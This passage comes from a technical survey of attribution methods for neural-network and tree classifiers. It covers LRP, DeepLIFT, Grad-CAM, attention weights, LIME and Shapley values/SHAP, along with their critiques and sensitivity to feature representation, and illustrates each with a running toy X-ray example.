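The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 received 5 from one input and −4.9 from another. The total is 0.1, so the shares are 50 and −49. They add up to 1, but each is far larger than the relevance being divided. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε-rule moves the total in the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 25 and −24.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. The other remedy divides positive and negative contributions by their own totals, then weights the two groups by numbers α and β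 that add up to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the shares are 2 and −1. This keeps the scores bounded, but the choice of α and β determines how strongly the map shows evidence against the class.

A less obvious fault of LRP is that its scores can depend on how the network carries out a calculation, even when the result is always the same. The toy score min(1, a + b) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is how one would build it from standard parts. For the case to explain, the ReLU outputs 0. The final score of 1 then comes entirely from the bias in the last step, so the basic rule leaves all the relevance with the bias and gives the regions (0, 0) instead of (0.625, 0.375). This fits a result that Shrikumar's group cites, that the original LRP rules, without the stabilisers, match gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Whether LRP overcomes saturation, as it is reputed to do, therefore depends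 on the rule and on how the network is built.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT passes back differences from a baseline instead of the score. It runs both the baseline and the input through the network and records how much each neuron changes. Where a neuron applies a function such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a multiplier, which is the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. The multipliers combine through the layers as derivatives do in the chain rule.

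In the ReLU version of the toy classifier, the ReLU's input goes from 1 at the baseline to −0.6 for the actual case, a change of −1.6, and its output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is −1/−1.6 = 0.625, even though the derivative at the actual input is zero. Each unit of evidence lowers the ReLU's input by 1, and each unit of ReLU output lowers the final score by 1, so the two minus signs cancel. Region A gets 0.625 × 1 = 0.625 and region B gets 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients here, using one backward pass and one extra forward pass.

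DeepLIFT's Rescale rule doesn't always agree with Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input and differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after a ReLU. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because derivatives depend only on the function. Giving the same attributions for networks that compute the same function is called implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists the Rescale rule and the standard LRP rules as having this property, but the counterexample shows that the Rescale rule doesn't always have it.

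An auditor who wants to know how the output depends on an applicant's data shouldn't get a different answer because a programmer rearranged the network's arithmetic without changing its output. If the reader wants to know about the steps the network actually takes, it is reasonable for the attributions to depend on them.

The Rescale rule also works poorly when a score requires two inputs at once. If a network computes the smaller of two numbers, starting from a baseline of zeros, the rule attributes the whole output to the smaller number, though the output would have been zero without the larger one. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. Integrated Gradients also attributes the whole output to the smaller number, and Sundararajan and colleagues accept this, remarking that preferring an even split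 is somewhat subjective. A map that shows only the weaker of two findings would be a strange explanation for a doctor whose diagnosis requires both.

### Grad-CAM's coarse grid

Grad-CAM follows gradients only partway back through the network. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, slide small pattern detectors across the picture. Each detector produces a grid of numbers, here called a convolutional map, that shows where its pattern occurs. Maps in late layers respond to complicated patterns, such as parts of objects, and still record roughly where they are. The layers after the convolutional ones lose these positions. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between detecting complicated patterns and keeping their positions.

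The method computes the gradient of the unconverted class score with respect to every cell of every map A^k. It averages these gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The weight α_k estimates how much the class score depends on pattern k. The ReLU keeps only the cells whose total is positive, so a Grad-CAM map can't show evidence against the class. Selvaraju's group included the ReLU because without it the map sometimes highlighted other objects too. Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

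In the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the last convolutional maps were grids of 14 by 14 cells. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, but its Grad-CAM map contains only 196 numbers, each covering a block 16 pixels wide. Software stretches the grid over the photograph and smooths the edges between cells, which produces the soft glowing shapes. The map can show that the evidence is somewhere around a cat's head, but not whether it is in an ear or the eye next to it.

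This is often enough for locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with boxes that people had drawn. Counting only the network's first choice of class, Grad-CAM got the class or the box wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps of the same network. This is a respectable result, since nobody had trained the network to locate objects. However, the test measures whether the map highlights the object, and if a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water instead.

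The averaging step causes a more serious fault than the coarse grid. For example, a single convolutional map might have two cells, both with the value 2, and a gradient of 3 at the left cell and −1 at the right. The average weight is 1, so both cells get the same positive score, even though the pattern in the right cell lowers the class score. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant called HiResCAM that avoids this by multiplying each cell's value by its own gradient, which here would give 6 and −2, though the resulting picture is less smooth.

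To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the Grad-CAM map by a map from Guided Backpropagation, which computes the plain gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps look crisp, but those for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph are nearly identical. The method can also miss features that count against the class, and it does badly in tests that randomise a network's weights. Guided Backpropagation adds fine detail to the combined map, such as the stripes on a cat, but the choice of animal comes from Grad-CAM.

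### Attention weights as explanations

Current text classifiers and language models are mostly transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. A gradient method scores each number in the list, and these scores add up to a score for the token. A language model is also a classifier, since it scores every possible next token at each step, so each token it writes has its own attribution map. Sundararajan and colleagues made such maps for an older kind of network that translated English into German. Most of the score for the German "und" came from "and", and most of the score for "morgen" came from "morning".

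Transformers seem to come with a ready-made explanation. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. The layer compares one token's query with every token's key and uses the softmax to turn the matches into attention weights that add up to 1. It then outputs the weighted sum of the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. The weights A show how much each token draws on every other token, so they may seem suitable as an attribution map.

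In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against using attention weights as explanations. As Sarpong and Commey recount the criticism, very different weights can produce the same or nearly the same prediction, so the weights the model happened to use can't be the only explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that attention could be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and proposed testing whether a given pattern of weights was plausible for the model. The two positions are compatible if attention weights are treated as a hypothesis to test rather than as the reason for a prediction.

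A simpler objection is that a token's contribution to the output is its attention weight multiplied by its value, so the weight alone can mislead. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace influence back to the input. Rollout leaves out the values, the layers between the attention layers, and the connections that bypass them. The paper cites earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that didn't depend on the text, which suggests that much of the useful computation happens elsewhere.

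### Propagation rules for transformers

LRP follows the whole calculation, but its basic rule applies to neurons that add up inputs with fixed weights, and in a transformer's attention layers the weights depend on the input. Early adaptations avoided parts of this problem. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) passed relevance back only as far as the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, because its aim was to find out which heads mattered. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of a 2022 extension by Ali and colleagues used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the blocks between them.

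That extension, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Achtibat and colleagues objected in 2024 that this ignores how the input determined the weights. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. The attention weight's half then passes back through the softmax, which AttnLRP approximates as linear around the current input. That relevance is then split equally between the query and the key.

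Equal splitting makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show. For example, the function x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, their product counts as one factor, so x₃ gets half the relevance, 12, and x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If the network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The group found the same kind of disagreement between two versions of a small attention network, without a softmax, that classified handwritten digits. Ordinary LRP has the same implementation problem, but here it affects the central operation of the transformer.

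You's group also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT, a widely used transformer, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They checked both methods against leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the class score. CP-LRP, the cruder method, agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did. Holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rules could do better in early ones. The group suspects that AttnLRP's handling of the softmax step explains the difference, because it uses a straight-line approximation, which suits small changes, and removing a whole word is a large change.

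AttnLRP still does better than CP-LRP on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of their scores, so this experiment isn't enough to conclude that CP-LRP is the better method. Leave-one-out is also a questionable way to judge a method that divides a score among inputs. In the multiplication example, setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes the whole output, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 24, and the scores add up to three times the output. Leave-one-out can also saturate, since removing region B from the toy X-ray leaves the score at 1. The experiment does show that a more elaborate propagation rule doesn't necessarily better predict the effect of removing words.

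Other recent work tries to fill gaps in the rules or make them easier to apply. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the transformer versions lacked attribution for position, meaning where each token stands in the text. Developers have also had to write rules for each type of layer, which is slow and invites mistakes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP over the record of elementary operations that software already keeps for computing gradients, so one program can serve many model designs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which explains forecasts, implements AttnLRP's approach as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. This needs only one backward pass and shows how close these rules remain to gradient times input.

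Some researchers now use the scores inside a larger system instead of displaying them. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to language models that also take images. It uses the relevance of individual tokens to reduce hallucinations (statements that the input doesn't support) while the model is running. It uses relevance rather than gradients because gradients can shrink or explode across many layers, whereas conserved relevance stays on the same scale as the output.

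Gradient methods are also still used for text classifiers. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) applied six attribution methods, including a version of Integrated Gradients, to a clinical text classifier. It scored the internal units in the model's 22nd and last layer, so the scores don't correspond directly to words. A clinician would still need someone to work out which words or ideas each unit responds to.

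## Computing attributions by removing features

Removal methods run the classifier on copies of the input with some features missing, and use the changes in the class score to work out how much each feature mattered. They need only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor could use them on a bank's credit model by submitting applications and reading the scores. Without access to the model itself, the auditor couldn't compute a gradient. Removal methods also work on decision trees, where gradients don't help because the output stays flat as a feature changes and then jumps.

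Removing a feature usually means replacing its value with another value, and the choice of replacement affects the result. For the toy X-ray classifier, with score min(1, a + b), a = 1 and b = 0.6, removing a region means setting its evidence to 0.

### Hiding one feature at a time

Occlusion hides a single feature, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score drops:

occlusion score of feature i = F(x) − F(x without i)

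In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus computed attributions by covering parts of photographs and measuring how the classifier's score changed. Leave-one-out applies the same procedure to words. In the toy case, the full score is 1. Hiding region A lowers it by 0.4, to 0.6, and hiding region B leaves it at 1, so the attribution is (0.4, 0).

An input with d features takes d + 1 runs of the classifier, so a photograph cut into 196 patches takes 197. The result is also easy to explain, because each number comes from an experiment the reader can picture.

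Occlusion removes only one feature at a time from an otherwise complete input, so it misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose region B's evidence were also 1. Hiding either region would leave the score at 1, so occlusion would give attributions of (0, 0) for a patient with strong signs of pneumonia in both regions. Hiding both together would reveal that they matter, but 196 patches make 19,110 pairs, and some features show an effect only when hidden in larger groups.

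### LIME

LIME removes random combinations of features and summarises the results with a simple model. It first divides the input into units that a person can read, which are words for a text and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for an image, according to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019). LIME then makes several thousand copies of the input with random units missing, and records the classifier's score for each. Finally, it fits a weighted sum to these scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The sum's coefficients, one per unit, are the attribution scores.

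The toy case has only four possible copies. If the intact X-ray gets a weight of 1, each copy with one region hidden gets 1/4, and the copy with both hidden gets 1/16, the best-fitting sum is 0.384, plus 0.52 if region A is present, plus 0.12 if region B is present. If the weights fell much faster, the scores for A and B would approach occlusion's (0.4, 0), and with equal weights they would be (0.7, 0.3). The scores therefore depend on what counts as close to the original. They also don't add up to the class score, because the fit includes a constant of 0.384 that belongs to neither region.

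With a hundred words, LIME can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, so a second run on the same text can produce a different explanation. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method and warns that a feature can even count for the prediction in one run and against it in another. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one case from breast cancer data, using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Only three features turned up consistently, and even the top three changed order. A doctor who saw a single run couldn't tell which features were stable.

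More copies make LIME's explanations more consistent but slower to compute. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 for three text classifiers, where the usual default is 5,000. On film reviews, it found that below 4,000 copies even a slight change in the number gave a very different explanation. Running the classifier takes up most of LIME's time, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer copies, but *BayLIME* (2020) points out that this makes the inconsistency worse.

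Another remedy is to fix the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. Every run then gives the same chart, so an auditor can reproduce it, but the chart is no more accurate. Repeating the run with different seeds is more informative because it shows how much the results vary. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) does this and counts explanations as stable if repeated runs give statistically equal results. Even a stable result depends on the replacement values. When *GLIME* (2023) compared explanations that used different replacement values, their top features overlapped by less than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with more than 2,000 copies.

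### Shapley values

Occlusion removes a feature from the full input, but one could equally well add the feature to an empty input. In the toy case, region A would then get 1 and region B 0.6, which add up to 1.6, more than the score. A feature's contribution depends on which other features are already present, so any single starting point looks arbitrary.

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this for players who earn a payoff together. If the players arrive one at a time, each player's marginal contribution is the amount the payoff rises when that player arrives. The player's credit, called its Shapley value, is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders of arrival. When this method is used to explain a classifier, the features are the players and the class score is the payoff. Sarpong and Commey trace this use back to Štrumbelj and Kononenko,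 who explained single classifications this way before SHAP existed.

The toy classifier's score is 0 with neither region, 1 with region A alone, 0.6 with region B alone and 1 with both. If we add region A first, the score rises by 1, and adding region B doesn't change it. If we add region B first, the score rises by 0.6, and adding region A raises it by the remaining 0.4. Region A's average contribution is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 and region B's is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3.

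For d features, let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present, minus the score when none are. The function v is called the value function. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to S. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before feature i. With three features, for example, this probability is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other feature, and 1/3 for both others.

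Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

The proof starts with games whose value is c when every member of some group is present and zero otherwise. Players outside the group never add anything, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which must add up to c. Every other game is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines its shares too. The toy classifier is the sum of three such games, worth 1 if region A is present, 0.6 if region B is present, and −0.6 if both are. The third game removes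 the excess above the cap. Splitting its −0.6 equally gives region A 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and region B 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Lundberg and Lee restated the result for models, using fewer axioms. The main one, consistency, requires that if a feature's marginal contributions are all at least as large in one model as in another, its score is too. They claimed that symmetry follows from consistency, but van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. A rule that always adds the features in the same order is complete and consistent but not symmetric. In the toy case, it gives (1, 0) if region A goes first and (0.4, 0.6) if region B does. Without symmetry, the axioms allow such an arbitrary order.

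### How SHAP avoids trying every subset

Each feature can be present or absent, so d features have 2ᵈ subsets, and calculating an exact Shapley value requires a score for every subset. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million, and a photograph cut into 50 regions has about 10¹⁵. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Scoring a single subset may also require averaging over many replacement values for the absent features, which multiplies the work.

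One solution is to draw random orders of the features and average the marginal contributions over them. The estimate is right on average, but halving its error takes four times as many orders.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses a regression instead. Like LIME, it runs the classifier on copies with features missing and fits a weighted sum, but it uses different weights. A copy with k of the d features present gets the weight

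(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With ten features, the weight is 0.1 for a copy with one feature present or one missing, and only about 0.0014 for a copy with five present. For the full and the empty input the formula divides by zero, so KernelSHAP forces the fit to be exact there, which guarantees completeness. In the toy case this means that the two scores must add up to 1 and come as close as possible to 1 for region A and 0.6 for region B. The answer is (0.7, 0.3), the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression gives Shapley values for any number of features if it includes every subset, though van Batenburg found gaps in their proof and filled them. In practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the subsets, so its scores are estimates and can also vary between runs.

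TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but only for decision trees and models that combine them. A tree has few distinct paths, and many subsets of features lead to the same leaf, so the algorithm can process those subsets together. Its running time grows with T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. A model with 100 trees, 32 leaves per tree and a depth of 5 takes some multiple of 80,000 steps, whereas trying every subset of 30 features would take about a billion runs. The values are exact only for a given definition of a missing feature. TreeSHAP offers two definitions, which give different scores when features are correlated.

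Some newer methods give up part of the Shapley value's definition to save time. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes a score that can be calculated in polynomial time, which doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, and proves that it equals the Shapley value whenever features interact at most in pairs. With interactions among three or more features, the score can go wrong in ways that Shapley values can't. In one of the paper's examples, a feature gets −0.05 even though adding a feature never lowers the payoff.

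### Four correct answers for one X-ray

The toy case now has four attributions for the same model and X-ray. The methods that use a baseline all use (0, 0).

| Method | Region A | Region B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast would the score change if this region's evidence changed slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0 | How far would the score fall if only this region were hidden? |
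| Integrated Gradients | 0.625 | 0.375 | How much of the score comes from this region if the evidence in both grows from zero in step? |
| Shapley values | 0.7 | 0.3 | How much does this region add, on average, if the regions appear one at a time in random order? |

All of these numbers are correct. A radiologist who suspects that the shadow in region B is a smudge on the detector wants to know whether the classifier would still produce this output without it, and occlusion correctly shows that it would. Someone who wants to divide the whole score between the regions needs one of the last two rows. Those rows differ because of the cap. Integrated Gradients stops crediting both regions once their combined evidence reaches 1, whereas a region that comes first in a Shapley order gets full credit for its evidence.

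Attribution methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features. Sampling error or poor settings may account for some of that disagreement, but the four rows in the toy case disagree without either.

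### Are the axioms a good reason to choose Shapley values?

Many people prefer Shapley values because of the axioms, which tell readers something about every chart even if they haven't studied the algorithm. For example, the bars account for the whole score, which isn't true of occlusion or LIME. Additivity is also useful in practice: the Shapley values for a model that averages 500 trees are the average of the Shapley values for each tree.

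But a fair way to divide a payoff may not be a good way to explain a model, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in detail in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Fairness matters when people split money they earned together, but features have no stake in their shares, and the person reading the chart usually wants to know something other than what each feature deserves.

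Much of Kumar and colleagues' mathematical criticism concerns how to define the score when features are missing, but they also object to additivity. It is the least obvious of the axioms, since the sum of two games has no clear meaning in most applications, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving zero to every feature that never contributes and dividing the total equally among the others. They admit that this rule would be useless for a plain weighted sum, because a feature with a huge effect would get the same score as one with a tiny effect, but they argue that Shapley values do the same thing to models that multiply features.

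A model that multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero, outputs 1 when their values are 10 and 0.1. If only one value is known, the expected output is still zero. Neither feature adds anything without the other, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. This even split is a reasonable account of what produced the output, since the output needs both features, but it is a poor guide to which feature to change. Raising the 10 by one changes the output from 1 to 1.1, while raising the 0.1 by one changes it to 11.

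A model with a single feature makes the problem with advice even clearer. Let the score be 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, so their Shapley value for x is +2. If they took this as a reason to raise x further, they would lower their score.

Kumar's group also argues that Shapley values average over comparisons that nobody would choose to make. They borrow an example about a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, because the wings can't grow without it, whereas either mutation could replace the other. The group thinks that dividing credit for the wings among all three conditions conflicts with this preference. The conflict is smaller than it sounds. If both mutations are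 present and the baseline has none of the three conditions, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6, so the temperature still ranks first. But a reader can't tell from these numbers that the temperature is necessary and that neither mutation is.

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) defend the game theory approach but agree that its axioms provide little justification for explaining models. The axioms only govern how to average the subset scores, not the value function, which defines the score when features are missing. Of the axioms, they consider only completeness critical, since it ties the attribution to the quantity that the reader wants explained. In their view, giving every order of arrival the same probability is just one option. Someone who knows that one feature causes another might allow only orders in which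 the cause comes first.

A feature the model ignores can still get a nonzero attribution, because the null player axiom applies to the game rather than the model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that such a feature isn't necessarily a null player. If the value function takes correlations into account, the ignored feature can still carry information about a used one. Il Idrissi's group gives an example about a whole dataset rather than one prediction, in which a model adds two features and ignores a third that is correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.8, Shapley values credit the ignored feature with 16% of the variation in the output. This might be useful to an auditor looking for proxies, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which columns the model reads.

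*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a complaint by Verdinelli and Wasserman that the magnitudes of Shapley values don't correspond to anything tangible, such as the effect of a feature in the model. This seems largely right for a single prediction. Region A's 0.7 is the average of 1 and 0.4. Someone could get either of those two numbers from an experiment on the X-ray, but no single experiment gives 0.7.

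### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest score?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva made a more drastic criticism. They argued that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly, judged against a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features have. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

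*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes/no features. The classifier behaves like an alarm that rings when it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors detects something. The case to explain is an alarm that is on but silent because no sensor has detected anything. When no sensor detects anything, the alarm stays silent whether or not it is on, so the sensors are relevant and the switch is irrelevant. But the switch gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each sensor gets −0.12.

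The alarm rings in 3 of the 16 possible combinations, and in 3 of the 8 in which it is switched on. Learning that it is on therefore makes ringing more likely, which is why the switch's score is positive. Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence based on the sign, because the switch plays no part either in keeping the alarm silent or in making it ring by the smallest possible change. That is true, but Shapley values measure something different, namely how the expected output moved from 3/16 to 0 as the inputs became known.

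Researchers checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes/no features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature received a nonzero score for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for some input, and in 1.90%, an irrelevant feature ranked highest for some input. These percentages include classifiers where only one of the 16 inputs is affected. Counted by input, the figures are about 10% for outranking and 0.16% for ranking highest. Most of these classifiers are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that no one would obtain by training on real data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features, but not that they are common in practice.

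*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example, a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone fixes the output at 1. The average output over all inputs is 0.75, and it is 1.25 when only the second feature is known to be 1. So the first feature adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is revealed second, which averages to 0. The second feature gets 0.25. Anyone who reads a score of zero as "no effect" will draw the wrong conclusion about the only feature that mattered for this output. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees a score of zero for features with no effect but allows other features to score zero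 too.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the natural objection that relevance and Shapley values are simply different measures, and replies that no sensible meaning of importance could give zero to a feature that decides the prediction. The paper also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that Shapley values reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. The two-feature model refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that logical relevance is the right standard for every reader. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as failing to match relevance, so any method with a different aim is bound to mislead by that definition.

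In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics now blame the usual value function rather than Shapley values themselves. Their replacement assigns 1 to any set of features that guarantees the prediction and 0 to any other set. The resulting Shapley values are 1/3 for each sensor and 0 for the switch in the silent alarm, and (1, 0) for the two-feature model, as most people would expect.

For the toy X-ray it also gives (1, 0), because region A's evidence guarantees a score of 1 by itself. That is a fifth defensible answer, but it hides the substantial evidence of pneumonia in region B. This value function only measures whether a set of features guarantees the output, so it can't represent partial evidence. For a model with a graded output, the user must also decide how small a change counts as no change.

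Guarantees are also hard to check. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no one knows a fast method that always works. Any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would be hard to compute for the same reason. For complex models, Létoffé's group therefore checks only a sample of inputs, so their "guarantee" means that the sample contained no counterexample.

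Using this shortcut, the group compared its scores with those of the SHAP software on 11 datasets, looking mainly at the top few features. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking), the average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for handwritten digits. The group describes this as "essentially no correlation", which fits most of the datasets but not the irises, and concludes that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. The low overlaps alone don't justify that conclusion. Raskutti and colleagues argue that one should benchmark two methods against each other only if they define an irrelevant feature the same way, and these two don't. The findings that most need rechecking are those based on treating a SHAP score near zero as proof that a feature had no effect.

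## Choosing the features, the baseline and the replacement values

Before a method computes any scores, someone has to decide what counts as one feature, which baseline to compare the input with, and which values replace the features the method removes. Attribution software has defaults for most of these settings, so people often make these choices without knowing it. The choices can change a map as much as switching methods would.

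### What counts as one feature

Cutting one part of an input into smaller pieces can change the attribution scores of the other parts. In the toy X-ray classifier, with score min(1, a + b), a = 1 and b = 0.6, the Shapley values (each feature's average contribution when features are added in random order) are 0.7 for region A and 0.3 for region B. Suppose the software cuts region A into two halves with evidence of 0.5 each. Region B then contributes 0.6 if it is added first, 0.5 if it is added after one half and nothing if it is added after both, so its Shapley value rises to (0.6 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. Each half of region A gets about 0.32. Region B now has the longest bar in the chart, although the model and the X-ray haven't changed.

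Categories in a table cause a similar problem. Many models receive a category such as occupation as one-hot columns, one yes/no column for each possible value. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used census data in which 12 features became 106 such columns. Occupation alone would have received 15 separate scores, so Patel had the explainers treat each category as one feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, point out that a chart can count not smoking twice, once because "smoker = no" is 1 and once because "smoker = yes" is 0. They add up the scores of all the columns that belong to one feature. This makes the chart easier to read, but the total can differ from the score the feature would get as a single unit. In the X-ray example, the two halves of region A have scores that add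 up to 0.63, while the whole region scores 0.7.

Even rounding a number can change a feature's score. Hwang and colleagues explained one person's result from a classifier that predicts income, then replaced the person's exact age with the median of one of 12 age ranges, keeping the classifier and the SHAP explainer fixed. The size of age's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth.

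Patel used a different classifier to run a similar test on 120 people, and also measured how much the scores change when the explainer is rerun. In all six ways of grouping ages, SHAP's score for age changed more than it did from rerunning the explainer, typically 2.4 to 59 times as much. LIME's score did so in only two. But the order of the features barely changed, and the top three were usually the same. The two papers used different data and models, so grouping may change the ranking for some models and not for others.

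Some of these changes are legitimate. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, grouping ages in front of a fixed model is equivalent to explaining that model's prediction for a person of a different age, against a baseline of people whose ages have also changed. With three age ranges of equal width, everyone under about 41 is entered as 29. A new score for age may correctly explain the prediction for a 29-year-old, but that is of little use to a 40-year-old applicant.

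### Units inside the model

Some researchers compute attribution scores for units inside a model, hoping that the units correspond to ideas rather than individual words. They often get the units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few units from a very large set.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether the scores of such units predict the effect of changing them. They took 32,768 units from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, and trained simple classifiers to tell from the units whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They computed attribution scores for these classifiers, then raised the activity of 116 units one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the language model's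 preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The rank correlation between the size of a unit's SHAP score and the size of its effect was only 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed much more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. So several methods can agree on a ranking that poorly predicts what an intervention would do.

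This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the scores explained the small classifiers, while the interventions acted on the language model, which may use the same units differently. SHAP's values for the linear classifier were exact, so computing them more accurately wouldn't have been possible.

Another problem with the result on direction is that it uses scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, a unit's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and in the 100 sentences used as the baseline. Both sets were drawn at random from the same collection, so the difference, including its sign, is mostly chance. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, but in a related test that switched units off, their correlation with the direction of the effect was still weak, at 0.09 to 0.14.

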